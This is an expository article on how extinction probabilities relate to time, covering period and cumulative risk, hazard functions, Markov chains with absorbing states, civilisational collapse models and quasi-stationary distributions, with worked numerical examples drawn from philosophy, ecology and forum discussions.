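# Modelling extinction probabilities over time in existential risk arguments

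## Period risk, cumulative risk and the time to extinction

Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Philosophers, biologists, economists and forecasters estimate its probability, some to assess the danger and others to work out how much effort reducing it is worth. Any such probability covers a period of time, even if the person giving it doesn't state one. The mathematics for relating these probabilities to time comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, such as the death of a patient or the failure of a machine.

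Take the sentence "the risk of extinction is 10%". A speaker could mean any of these:

- Humanity has a 10% chance of dying out by a stated date, such as 2100.
- In each century that humanity reaches, it has a 10% chance of dying out before the century ends.
- Humanity has a 10% chance of dying out during one particular century, such as the 22nd.
- Humanity has a 10% chance of dying out at some time, however distant, and so a 90% chance of never dying out.
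- There is a 10% chance that nobody is alive at a given moment, such as the first day of the year 3000.

These claims differ widely. If the risk is 10% in every century, humanity has a 65% chance of dying out within a thousand years. If the chance of ever dying out is 10%, the chance over a thousand years cannot be more than 10%. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100 does not determine the risk after 2100. The claim about the year 3000 gives the same probability as a claim about extinction at any point before then, because extinction is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause extinction, distinguishes avoiding extinction for a finite period from avoiding it forever, and concludes that neither probability is informative without its time scope and the assumptions behind it.

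### The time to extinction and four ways to describe it

All five claims are about the same number, the length of time from now until the last human dies, usually called T. Because T is unknown, a model gives it a probability distribution, and the quantities below describe that distribution in different ways. Some writers measure T from a different starting point. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses T for the species' whole lifespan, counted from its origin some hundreds of thousands of years ago.

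The **survival probability** is the chance that humanity has not gone extinct by a time t years from now:

S(t) = P(T > t)

It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall, since humanity cannot be alive in 2200 without having been alive in 2100.

The **cumulative risk** is the rest of the probability, the chance of extinction at any point between now and t:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t) = 1 − S(t)

As t goes to infinity, cumulative risk approaches a limit, which is the eventual extinction probability. Standard treatments often take this limit to be 1. For example, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, list S(t) falling to zero among the properties of a survival function. For humanity, this is an assumption that a model need not make.

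The **event density**, f(t), describes how the chance of extinction is spread over possible dates. The area under the density between two dates is the chance that extinction happens between them. For a short interval of length Δt starting at t, that chance is about f(t) × Δt. The density is also the rate at which the survival curve, S(t), falls, so f(t) = −S′(t), where S′(t) is the slope of the curve.

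The **hazard**, h(t), is the rate of extinction at a moment, given that humanity has lasted until that moment. Stroustrup (2018), in *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging*, puts the same idea in terms of individual lives: the hazard measures how likely it is that a typical individual who is alive now will soon die. In symbols, it is the limit of

P(t < T ≤ t + Δt | T > t) / Δt

as Δt shrinks to zero, where the upright bar means "given that". This works out to the density divided by the survival probability, h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

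Density and hazard both have the unit "per year", and they are equal at the present moment because S(0) is 1. This may be why people mix them up so often, as *From Lab to Landscape* (2026), a study of pesticides and pollinating insects, warns. In human lifespans, the density at age 105 is low because few newborns live long enough to die at that age. The hazard at 105 is high because a person who is already that old has a large chance of dying within the year.

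Writers, including Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, also describe the density loosely as "the probability of extinction at time t". Strictly, a density must be multiplied by a length of time to give a probability. In these models, the chance that T takes any one exact value is zero.

Many arguments about extinction divide time into periods, such as years or centuries, instead of treating it as continuous. The counterpart of the hazard is then the **period risk**, the chance of extinction during a period given survival to its start.

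### The 22nd century, seen from today and seen from 2100

"The chance of extinction during the 22nd century" has two meanings, which can give very different numbers. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of dying out before the end of 2100 and, if it survives, a 10% chance of dying out in the following hundred years. The period risk of the 22nd century is then 10%. But seen from today, the chance of extinction in that century is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, because humanity has only an 80% chance of reaching it.

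The 10% is a conditional probability, since it takes survival to 2100 as given. The 8% is unconditional. To get from the survival curve to the conditional figure for the interval between t₀ and t₁, subtract and divide:

P(t₀ < T ≤ t₁ | T > t₀) = (S(t₀) − S(t₁)) / S(t₀) = 1 − S(t₁)/S(t₀)

In the illustration, S is 0.80 at the end of 2100 and 0.72 at the end of 2200, and (0.80 − 0.72)/0.80 gives back the 10%.

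The gap between the conditional and unconditional figures widens as the earlier danger grows. Suppose instead that humanity has a 90% chance of dying out before the end of 2100 and, if it survives, a 50% chance of dying out in the 22nd century. Seen from today, the chance of extinction in the 22nd century is only 5%. Half of the futures that reach that century end there, but someone who saw only the 5% might think it fairly safe. For the same reason, a fall in the unconditional figures from century to century is not evidence that the danger is falling, since they fall partly because humanity is less likely to have survived to each later century.

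One convenience of unconditional figures is that they add up exactly, because extinction happens at most once. In the first illustration, the chance of extinction by 2200 is 20% plus 8%, or 28%. Adding the two period risks instead gives 30%, which is too high.

A probability can also be conditional on a cause. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) to derive a yearly extinction risk of 0.00016% from genetically engineered pandemics once the necessary technology exists. The yearly chance of such a pandemic is 0.08%, so the chance of extinction if one happens is 0.00016/0.08, or 0.2%. Both 0.00016% and 0.2% could be reported as "the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic", but the second is more than a thousand times the first.

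### From period risks to cumulative risk

Call the period risks r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ. Humanity gets through the first period with probability 1 − r₁. If it does, it gets through the second with probability 1 − r₂, and the chance of getting through both is the product of the two. Carrying on to the end of the nth period gives

S(n) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

and so

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

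Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, applies the same product of yearly survival chances to a species, a civilisation or the data on a hard drive. He assumes only that survival has some definition and that non-survival is permanent.

The formula does not require the risks in different centuries to be independent. It would if the r's were unconditional, but each period risk is conditional on survival through the earlier periods, and multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities is always valid. The estimates of the r's can still be wrong if they ignore how one century affects the next. For example, if a nuclear war in this century would leave the survivors more fragile in the next, r₂ has to be an average over all the histories that reach the second century, including those with a war.

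When every period has the same risk r, the product becomes a power:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses this version to connect period risk with cumulative risk over very long spans. In one of his examples, humanity has even a one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, only if the risk per century is below about two in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, though the formula yields 1.8.)

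The continuous version follows from the same argument with very short periods. Cut the time from now to t into many steps of length Δt. In each step the period risk is about h × Δt, so S(t) is a long product of factors of the form 1 − h × Δt. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and for small x the logarithm of 1 − x is very nearly −x. The logarithm of S(t) is therefore close to minus the sum of all the h × Δt. As the steps shrink, that sum becomes an integral, which gives

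S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. The integral has a name of its own, the cumulative hazard, and it is easy to mistake for the cumulative risk. It is not a probability and can be larger than 1.

The chance of surviving to a given date depends only on the average hazard up to that date. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this to extend their results to varying rates, replacing the constant rate with the average rate over the interval and leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged. For example, humanity has the same chance of surviving a century if the hazard is 0.3% a year for the first fifty years and 0.1% a year for the next fifty as it does if the hazard is 0.2% a year throughout. Reversing the order of the two periods does not change this chance, but it does change how long humanity can expect to last within the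 century.

### When adding the risks is good enough

People often skip the product and add the period risks, or multiply a yearly risk by the number of years. With two periods, the exact cumulative risk is

r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂

so the sum is too high by the product of the two risks. The error comes from counting the second period's risk in full, as though humanity were certain to be there to face it. With any number of periods, the sum is never too low.

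When many small period risks add up to a total s, the true cumulative risk is close to 1 − exp(−s), and the sum overstates it by about half of s squared as long as s is small. A total of 1% corresponds to a true cumulative risk of 0.995%, 10% to 9.5%, 50% to 39%, and 100% to 63%. Above 100%, the sum cannot be a probability. Most estimates of extinction risk are rough enough that adding period risks is reasonable up to a total of about 10%, but the approximation gets steadily worse above that.

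The cumulative risk determines this, and it can grow large even when the yearly risks are small. The table applies the exact formula to three illustrative yearly risks, each held constant.

| Yearly risk | Risk over a century | Risk over a millennium | Risk over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | practically 100% |

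In the last cell, the chance of survival is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. The figures repeat along the diagonals because, when the yearly risk is small, cumulative risk depends almost entirely on the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years. Wherever that product is 1, cumulative risk is about 63%, or 1 − 1/e. The first row is most likely to surprise readers, because a risk of one in ten thousand a year is far below what most people would worry about in their own lives, yet over ten thousand years it makes extinction more likely than survival.

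### Converting back to a yearly risk

To go from a cumulative risk R over n years to the constant yearly risk that would produce it, reverse the formula:

r = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) at one in six over a hundred years. If the risk is the same every year, it comes to 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18% a year. Dividing one sixth by a hundred gives 0.167%, which is slightly too low.

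People have more trouble with the percentages here than with the formula. In *curious if gwwc takes into account existential risk*, a forum thread about the charity group Giving What We Can, one participant converts Ord's figure to 0.0018 a year, or roughly 0.2%, and corrects an earlier message that said 0.2 instead of 0.2%. Another participant had wondered whether the right answer was 2%. A yearly risk of 0.2 would mean 20%, and at that rate humanity would be very unlikely to last another twenty years.

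Cumulative risk also depends on the number of years covered. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), which forecasts extinction from the number of humans born so far, gives a risk of about 0.2% a year during the 21st century and a 13% chance of extinction by the century's end. These figures are consistent, because a 13% risk over the 84 years from 2016 to 2100 is about 0.17% a year, which rounds to 0.2%. But a risk of exactly 0.2% a year would add up to 15% over those 84 years, and to 18% over a full hundred years, so applying the rounded rate to a whole century gives a result five percentage points above the paper's own.

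A model may also concentrate the risk in part of the interval. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* assumes that nobody can yet engineer a pathogen capable of causing extinction, so the risk is zero until the technology arrives and constant afterwards. Its exponent therefore includes only the years after that arrival. For a given cumulative risk, fewer years at risk mean a higher risk in each. If all of a one-in-six risk fell in the last fifty years of a century, the yearly risk in those years would be 0.36%, twice the figure for an even spread over the century. The cumulative forecast would be the same in both cases.

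### A constant risk of 20% per century

Several of the best-known arguments about existential risk assume a constant period risk. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophical paper on the value of reducing existential risk, uses 20% per century as its example of a pessimistic view. The table projects this rate forward, again as an illustration.

| Century from now | Risk, given survival to its start | Chance, seen from today, that extinction falls in it | Cumulative risk by its end |
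|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2nd | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| 3rd | 20% | 12.8% | 48.8% |
| 5th | 20% | 8.2% | 67.2% |
| 10th | 20% | 2.7% | 89.3% |

The chance of surviving all ten centuries is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Adding ten risks of 20% would wrongly give a 200% chance of extinction. The values in the third column fall by a fifth each century, so the first century is always the most likely one for extinction, even though every century is equally dangerous to the people living in it.

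A constant hazard has no memory. If humanity is still here after a thousand years, its chance of getting through the next century is 80%, as it was at the start, and its prospects for the next thousand years are again 11%. This follows from the formula for conditional survival. With a constant hazard h, the survival curve is exp(−ht), and the chance of lasting a further u years after having lasted t is

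S(t + u)/S(t) = exp(−h(t + u)) / exp(−ht) = exp(−hu)

The result does not depend on t. Schultheis and colleagues note that only the exponential curve has this property, so any model in which the past does not affect future risk has a constant hazard.

A person's risk of death rises with age. According to Stroustrup, it doubles about every eight years, so an old person can expect fewer remaining years than a young one. The naked mole rat, a burrowing rodent, comes much closer to a constant hazard. Whole species also seem to have a roughly constant extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite studies of how long many groups of organisms lasted, in which a constant rate is a good approximation. They rely on those studies only for natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, and make no such claim about nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which earlier species never faced. They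 count T from the origin of the species, while others count it from today. Where the rate is constant, this difference doesn't matter, because the time remaining has the same distribution as the whole lifespan had at the beginning.

Lack of memory applies to a process whose rate is known. If someone is unsure of the rate, a long record of survival can still be evidence that it is low, because long survival is less likely at a high rate.

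At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity's median lifetime is the time t at which the survival probability S(t) falls to one half. Solving 0.8ᵗ = 0.5 gives 3.1 centuries, or about 310 years. The mean lifetime is the average of T over all possible futures, weighted by probability. It equals the area under the survival curve, which is 1/h for a constant hazard h. A risk of 20% per century corresponds to a hazard of 0.223 per century, slightly more than 0.2 because the hazard applies continuously to a shrinking probability of survival. The mean is therefore about 4.5 centuries, or 450 years.

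Counting in whole centuries gives slightly different means. The Simple Model in *High risk, low reward* gives each century that humanity completes the same value, and its sum for the expected number of completed centuries is

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = (1 − r)/r = 4

Including the century in which extinction happens raises the expected number of centuries to 1/r, or 5. Treating time as continuous gives about 4.5, because extinction comes on average slightly before the middle of the final century. At the paper's optimistic risk of 0.1% per century, the three methods nearly agree, giving 999, 1,000 and 999.5 centuries.

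The mean is longer than the median because T cannot be less than zero but has no upper limit. Half of the possible futures end within 310 years, but 11% last more than 1,000 years and about 1% last more than 2,000, and these few long futures raise the mean. For any constant hazard, the mean is 1.44 times the median, and humanity has a 37% chance of surviving to the mean. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year as averaging one extinction every 10,000 years. This is correct as a mean, but a species facing that rate has a 50% chance of dying out within about 6,900 years and a 63% chance of dying out within 10,000.

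## Going extinct and being extinct

On the survival curve, the probability that humanity has gone extinct by 2200 is the same as the probability that nobody is alive in 2200. The two are equal only because an extinct species does not come back. Many other outcomes that writers on existential risk worry about, such as the collapse of civilisation, might not last. For those outcomes, the probability that one has happened by a given year can be much higher than the probability that it still holds in that year.

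A Markov chain keeps track of both. It is a model of something that is always in one of several states and may move to another at each step, where the chance of each move depends only on the present state and not on how the process got there. The simplest chain for extinction has two states. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the chances of each move are:

| State at the start of the century | Alive at its end | Extinct at its end |
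|---|---|---|
| Alive | 80% | 20% |
| Extinct | 0% | 100% |

The 100% in the bottom row makes extinction an absorbing state, which the process never leaves. In *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*, Méléard and Villemonais (2011) use chains with more states, where each state is a population size. Zero is absorbing in these chains because there can be no births without individuals, and they assume there is no immigration. Local populations often don't meet that assumption. For example, wild dogs can disappear from a reserve and return when conservationists release new packs there. A species that is extinct everywhere can't return this way because it has no other population to supply immigrants.

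### Extinct by a date and extinct at a date

The proof that the two probabilities are equal takes only a few lines. Suppose humans are alive now, and pick a future time t.

If nobody is alive at t, the last human must have died at t or earlier, so humanity has gone extinct by t. This holds for any state, absorbing or not, because you can only be in a state you did not start in if you have entered it. If extinction is absorbing, the converse also holds, since humanity is still extinct at t if it has gone extinct by t. The two claims then imply each other, so they have the same probability, 1 − S(t).

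The argument holds for any size of risk and does not need the Markov assumption. If the state is not absorbing, only the first half of the argument holds, so the chance of being in the state at t is at most the chance of having entered it by t. The difference is the chance of having entered the state but no longer being in it at t.

Cumulative risk equals the chance of being extinct, but period risk does not. People easily confuse the three in ordinary language. An online essay about how philanthropists should discount the future considered the possibility that today's fairly high probability of extinction will continue indefinitely. A commenter found this wording odd. Once humanity has died out, the chance that it goes extinct at some later time is 0 and the chance that it is extinct at any later time is 1, so neither probability continues at its old level. Period risk can stay the same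 for ever, because it applies only to futures in which humanity has survived until then.

The essay took a yearly extinction risk of 0.2%, calculated that humanity would then have a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 10,000 years, and treated that tiny chance as a reason to doubt that the risk could stay so high. The commenter correctly replied that a lasting risk of 0.2% just means that extinction would probably come much sooner. The 1 in 500 million figure is the chance of surviving that long at that risk, not the chance that the risk persists. The author also cited the roughly 200,000 years that humanity has already survived, which is real evidence, but mostly about natural causes of extinction.

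Moral philosophers also distinguish going extinct from being extinct, but for a different purpose. They use the first to discuss the suffering and deaths of the people alive at the time, and the second to discuss the absence of everyone who would have lived afterwards. They disagree about whether that absence is bad at all. The number of people who never exist depends on whether extinction is an absorbing state, because a thousand-year gap in human history would remove far fewer people than a permanent end.

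### When the state can end

Leaving extinction aside for now, suppose the state of interest is "there is no technological civilisation on Earth". In each period, an existing civilisation collapses with chance e, and if there is none, one arises again with chance g.

The chance that a collapse has happened at least once within n periods is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, by the same reasoning as for extinction, and it tends to 1. The chance pₙ that there is no civilisation after n periods behaves differently. Earth can be without one after the next period in two ways: it was already without one and did not recover, or it had one and lost it. So

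pₙ₊₁ = pₙ(1 − g) + (1 − pₙ)e

Setting pₙ₊₁ equal to pₙ gives the level at which the probability settles, e/(e + g). The distance to that level shrinks by the factor 1 − e − g in every period, and so, starting from a world with a civilisation,

pₙ = e/(e + g) × (1 − (1 − e − g)ⁿ)

With e = 1% and g = 0.5%, the long-run level is two thirds.

| Periods from now | Chance that a collapse has ever happened | Chance that there is no civilisation at that time |
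|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 35.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 52.0% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 66.6% |

On average, a civilisation lasts 100 periods (1/e) and a gap between civilisations lasts 200 (1/g), so in the long run Earth has no civilisation for two thirds of the time. This fraction is the same whether or not there is a civilisation at the start.

The columns are nearly equal over the first ten periods because a recent collapse has had little time to end. They diverge only over spans long enough for recovery. Two people who put the long-run risk of collapse at 99% and 67% may therefore agree about every event in the model, if the first means the probability that a collapse has ever happened and the second means the probability that one is ongoing.

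### Which outcomes are permanent?

Whether extinction is an absorbing state depends on how one defines it. An article in Salon (2023) defines "terminal extinction" as our species dying out and remaining gone forever, so a temporary absence of humans would not count. If extinction means only that no *Homo sapiens* is alive, it is almost certainly permanent, but not by definition, since some later intelligence could in principle recreate humans from stored genetic material. Allowing for that possibility would not noticeably change any estimate of extinction risk.

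The article distinguishes terminal extinction from "final extinction", in which our species disappears and leaves no successors. A chain that represents both needs at least three states: humans exist; successors exist but humans do not; neither exists. A move from the first state to the second is terminal extinction without final extinction. The philosophical paper *‘Humanity’* argues that people understand the word "humanity" in several ways, and that whether we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on which meaning they have in mind. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every transition probability in this chain and still give different risks of "human extinction", because one counts only the third state as extinction and the other also counts the second.

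Conservation biologists often study whether a population will fall below a threshold, and they have separate measures for falling below it and being below it. In *A comparison of population viability measures*, Trouillier, Meyer and colleagues (2023) simulated 4,574 virtual mammal species on three habitat maps, with a hundred runs of a hundred years for each combination. Their "risk of decline" is the share of runs in which the population is at or below the threshold at the end. Their "probability of quasi-extinction" is the share in which it drops below the threshold at least once. If 30 runs in 100 drop below and 12 of those recover and stay above, the probability of quasi-extinction is 30% and the risk of decline is 18%. With a threshold of zero, the two would be equal, as in the proof. The same distinction applies to humans when extinction is defined by a higher threshold. One forecasting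 tournament counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, though the survivors could have descendants.

Suppose instead that all intelligent life on Earth disappears. Humans are gone for good, but intelligence might evolve again. One participant in an online debate about recovery put the chance that it would not at only about 0.05%. The estimate starts from the 66 million years between the last mass extinction and the present, doubles them to get a mean waiting time of 132 million years, and assumes that the wait follows an exponential distribution and that Earth stays habitable for another billion years:

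exp(−1,000/132) ≈ 0.0005

Another participant thought that Earth would remain suitable for intelligent life for only 100 to 500 million years. With those figures, the same formula gives a chance of 2.3% at 500 million years and 47% at 100 million, so this one assumption can change the answer almost a thousandfold. The mean wait is even less certain, because it is estimated from a single case, and any species able to make the calculation will find that intelligence evolved at least once, however rare it is. The estimate therefore gives little support to treating the loss of intelligent life as temporary. It does show that treating the loss as permanent means making an assumption about evolution and how long Earth stays habitable, which a model should state.

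### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, but philosophers disagree about the exact definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) first considers defining it as the extinction of the human species, and finds this inadequate. Humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must be *premature* extinction. The replacement of *Homo sapiens* by an equally intelligent and sentient successor also need not be a catastrophe. Greaves therefore revises the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Even this leaves out outcomes that might be about as bad, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can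 support.

One definition Greaves considers counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This definition is ex post, meaning that whether an event qualifies depends on how things turn out. If a dictatorship takes over the world, nobody at the time can be certain whether an existential catastrophe has occurred, because the regime might still fall. In a Markov chain, "dictatorship that will last" and "dictatorship that will fall" cannot be two states, because a state may not contain facts about the future. The modeller instead needs states such as "dictatorship with permanent control" and "dictatorship without it", which could look the same to most people living under them.

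The alternative, an ex ante definition, uses *expected* value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability. An event qualifies if it lowers the expected value of the future by more than a fraction α of what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Greaves suggests α could reasonably be 90% or 50%.

The choice between the ex ante and ex post definitions affects whether the outcome is absorbing. Suppose a takeover leaves humanity with a 5% chance of a full recovery and otherwise with a future worth nothing. Expected value drops by 95%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe on the ex ante definition, even with α at 90%. If humanity then recovers, it has come back from an existential catastrophe on the ex ante definition, whereas on the ex post definition none took place. On the ex ante definition, the same history could also contain another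 one later. It will always be true that the first catastrophe happened, as with any past event, but the condition it brought about was not absorbing. So unlikely a recovery would seem to be an "existential eucatastrophe", a term Greaves mentions for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

Greaves also describes a dictatorship that takes over and uses technology to make its control permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. Everybody else goes on hoping, and may later discover the truth. If the definition compares expected value before and after people update on the discovery, the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe, although it changed only what people knew. Greaves would rather call the takeover the catastrophe. The definition could give this result by counting only what an event causes, not what it reveals, or by using objective chances instead of anybody's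 evidence. The choice of definition affects when a model of risk over time counts a catastrophe. If the takeover came in 2090 and the discovery in 2110, Greaves's preferred approach would include the takeover in the cumulative risk by 2100, while the evidence-based definition would add a catastrophe in the following century.

### A second absorbing state

Humanity might also reach a condition in which extinction is no longer a serious possibility. The simplest way to model this is to add a second absorbing state, lasting safety. In each period that humanity is still at risk, it goes extinct with probability e, reaches safety with probability s, and otherwise stays at risk.

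To go extinct in period k, humanity must remain at risk for k − 1 periods and then die out, which has the probability (1 − e − s)ᵏ⁻¹ × e. Adding these up over the first n periods gives

cumulative risk = e/(e + s) × (1 − (1 − e − s)ⁿ)

As n grows, the last factor approaches 1, so the probability of eventual extinction is e/(e + s). The long-run share of time without a civilisation has the same formula, with g in place of s, but it describes a process that moves back and forth for ever. Here the process makes one permanent move, and e/(e + s) is the probability that the move is to extinction.

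With e = 2% and s = 3% per century:

| Centuries from now | Extinct | Safe | Still at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 16.1% | 24.1% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 25.7% | 38.5% | 35.8% |
| 50 | 36.9% | 55.4% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 39.8% | 59.6% | 0.6% |
| Limit | 40% | 60% | 0% |

"The risk of extinction is 40%" and "the risk of extinction over the next thousand years is 16%" are both true in this model. The 40% is the eventual risk, which depends only on the ratio of e to s and doesn't indicate when extinction might happen. If both chances were a tenth as large, the eventual risk would still be 40%, but the risk over ten centuries would be about 2%. If s were zero, eventual extinction would be certain for any positive e.

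The risk given survival falls over time, even though e never changes. After ten centuries, humanity is already safe in about 29% of the futures in which it survives, so its average risk in the eleventh century is 1.4% instead of 2%. Someone who knew that humanity was still at risk would still put that century's risk at 2%.

### Repeated collapse and recovery

Real histories might combine temporary collapses, permanent extinction and a chance of lasting safety. One family of models, posted on an online forum, includes all three. Its author thought that discussions of civilisational collapse stop too early, at whether humanity would recover, because a recovered civilisation would have to get through the same dangers again, perhaps more than once.

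The simplest model has a preindustrial state, an industrial state, and a perilous state, in which technology is powerful enough to wreck civilisation but there are not yet any self-sustaining settlements. A multiplanetary state and an interstellar state come next. Extinction and the interstellar state are absorbing. The author treats an interstellar civilisation as permanently safe, but concedes that a few dangers, including a hostile AI, could in principle still destroy it.

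Chains like this are easy to solve. For each state that is not absorbing, the chance of eventual extinction is the average of the chances in the states that could come next, weighted by the probability of moving to each. That gives one linear equation per state. As an illustration, suppose that when humanity leaves the perilous state, it goes extinct with probability 1/6, collapses with probability 1/3 and reaches safety with probability 1/2. Suppose also that a collapsed civilisation has a 90% chance of returning to the perilous state and otherwise dies out. If u is the chance of eventual extinction from the perilous state and v the chance from collapse,

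u = 1/6 + v/3

v = 0.1 + 0.9u

The solution is u = 28.6% and v = 35.7%. Of the 28.6 percentage points, only 16.7 come from futures in which humanity dies out without ever collapsing, and the other 11.9 come from futures with at least one collapse.

In this illustration, a collapse reduces the chance of reaching safety by a tenth, from 71.4% to 64.3%. That tenth is the chance of failing to recover, because a recovered civilisation in the model has the same prospects as ours. The forum author doubts that it would in reality, because each civilisation uses up the most accessible coal, oil and metals, and guesses that phosphate for fertiliser would run short by the second or third restart. A more complex version of the model therefore counts previous collapses as part of the state, so that the odds can worsen each time. This is a standard way to include history in a Markov chain, where the chance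 of a move depends only on the present state.

In an early set of estimates, which the author asked readers not to take too seriously, humanity has a 52% chance of becoming interstellar from its present position, a 23% chance from a preindustrial state, and a 28% chance from a later perilous state, after a recovery. By this measure, a fall to preindustrial conditions is 56% as bad as extinction, because it lowers the chance from 52% to 23%. A preindustrial civilisation in the model has to pass through a perilous state before becoming interstellar, so its chance of getting back to one is about 23/28, or roughly 80%. The author is thus fairly optimistic about recovery in the usual sense, and most of the loss comes from the assumption that the recovered civilisation would have about half our chance of becoming interstellar.

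Smaller setbacks can matter in the same way. In another example, a depression delays progress by ten years while the yearly risk of a major catastrophe is 0.2%. The delay adds about 2% to the chance of such a catastrophe before humanity leaves the perilous state. If a catastrophe lowers the chance of success by a fifth, the depression lowers it by about 0.4%.

None of these inputs has much evidence behind it. An earlier forum post, *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, proposed work of this kind, and Michael Wiebe commented that the assumptions would almost entirely determine the estimates. He expected very wide confidence intervals, and thought that a toy model could help to frame the question but that going further would add little. The 56% supports his view, since it follows mostly from a guess about how a second civilisation would fare. Still, the model makes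 that dependence clear, so a person who disagrees with the result knows which assumption to dispute. Another objection, to the whole exercise, is that if even one collapse is extremely unlikely, a sequence of collapses is more unlikely still, so the extra states hardly affect the answer.

### Why a population can look stable before it dies out

A process that is certain to end in an absorbing state can appear stable for a very long time first. This is common in population biology. Competition for food and space stops a population from growing without limit, and in the models that Méléard and Villemonais survey, every population eventually dies out by chance. Before that, its size may fluctuate around the same level for many generations. *Quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic processes with an absorbing state* points out that the absorbing state is the only truly stationary state of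 a finite system of this kind, and that simulations that seem to measure a steady state are measuring something temporary.

That temporary regime is the quasi-stationary state. At any given time, population size has some distribution across the possible histories in which the population has not yet died out. If this distribution stays the same as time passes, it is a quasi-stationary distribution. *Quasi-stationary distributions and sharp metastable asymptotics for birth--death processes* (2026) contrasts it with the ordinary stationary distribution, which describes the population's eventual fate but not the period before it, which may be long.

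For example, the collapse model can include a 0.1% chance of extinction in every period, with or without a civilisation, while e stays at 1% and g at 0.5%. Because extinction is equally likely in both conditions, the share of surviving futures without a civilisation still tends to two thirds. After 1,000 periods, the probabilities are 63% for extinction, 25% for survival without a civilisation and 12% for survival with one. After 5,000 periods, the chance that humans are still alive is less than 1%, but if they are, the probability that they have no civilisation is still about two thirds.

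If the extinction risk were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the surviving futures would still split two to one. So however long an observer inside the model recorded the rise and fall of civilisations, they could not learn from the split how close the whole process was to ending. Similarly, a steady or growing population shows that nothing has killed everybody yet, but it is poor evidence about the chance of an event that would.

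Méléard and Villemonais prove that a process in its quasi-stationary state has a constant hazard. If a population starts in the quasi-stationary distribution and survives for a time t, its distribution given survival is, by definition, the one it started with. Its chance of lasting a further time u is therefore the same as it was at the beginning. Only an exponential survival curve is memoryless in this way, so S(t) = exp(−θt) for some rate θ. This is one reason why a constant extinction rate can be a good approximation even for a population with complicated internal dynamics, provided it has lasted long enough for its starting point to stop mattering.

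Méléard and Villemonais stress that a process may settle into its quasi-stationary distribution well before the typical time of extinction or only long after it, in which case almost no population survives long enough to show that distribution. In the collapse example, the process has plenty of time to settle, because the influence of the starting state halves about every 46 periods, while the chance of survival halves about every 693. Some processes have no quasi-stationary distribution.

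Experiments with *Daphnia magna*, a small water flea, give mixed support. *Experimental demonstration of a two phase population extinction hazard* reports two of them. In one, extinction risk very early on depended mainly on the initial population size, and a more stable quasi-stationary phase gradually took over. In the other, only habitat size had a clear effect.

How long the stable-looking phase lasts depends on population size and on the kind of bad luck involved. Yahalom and Shnerb (2018), in *Phase diagram for logistic systems under bounded stochasticity*, study populations subject both to chance in individual births and deaths and to good and bad conditions that affect everyone at once. They find three regimes:

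- In the "inactive" regime, the mean time to extinction grows only with the logarithm of the initial population, so doubling the population adds a fixed amount of time.
- In the "active" regime, the time grows exponentially with carrying capacity, the number of individuals that the environment can support. Every additional block of individuals multiplies the time by the same factor.
- Between these is a regime in which the time grows as a power of carrying capacity, so that each doubling of capacity multiplies the time by a fixed factor.

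Independent bad luck in births and deaths does not threaten a population of eight billion. The danger comes from events that hit everyone together, and a large population gives much less protection against those. In models where catastrophes suddenly remove a large part of the population, mean persistence time rises far more slowly with population size than in models without catastrophes.

### The intrinsic mean time to extinction

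The ecologists Volker Grimm and Christian Wissel turned the quasi-stationary state into a measure of how well a population can persist. Gusset, Müller and Grimm (2012), in *Establishment probability in newly founded populations*, explain the method and apply it to African wild dogs. It describes the chance P₀(t) that the population has died out by time t with two constants:

P₀(t) = 1 − c₁ × exp(−ω₁t)

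The constant ω₁ is the hazard once the population has reached its quasi-stationary state, called the established phase. Its inverse, Tₘ = 1/ω₁, is the intrinsic mean time to extinction. The other constant, c₁, depends on the population's starting state. It is 1 for a population that begins in the established phase, and less than 1 for a population that starts so small that it may die out before reaching that phase.

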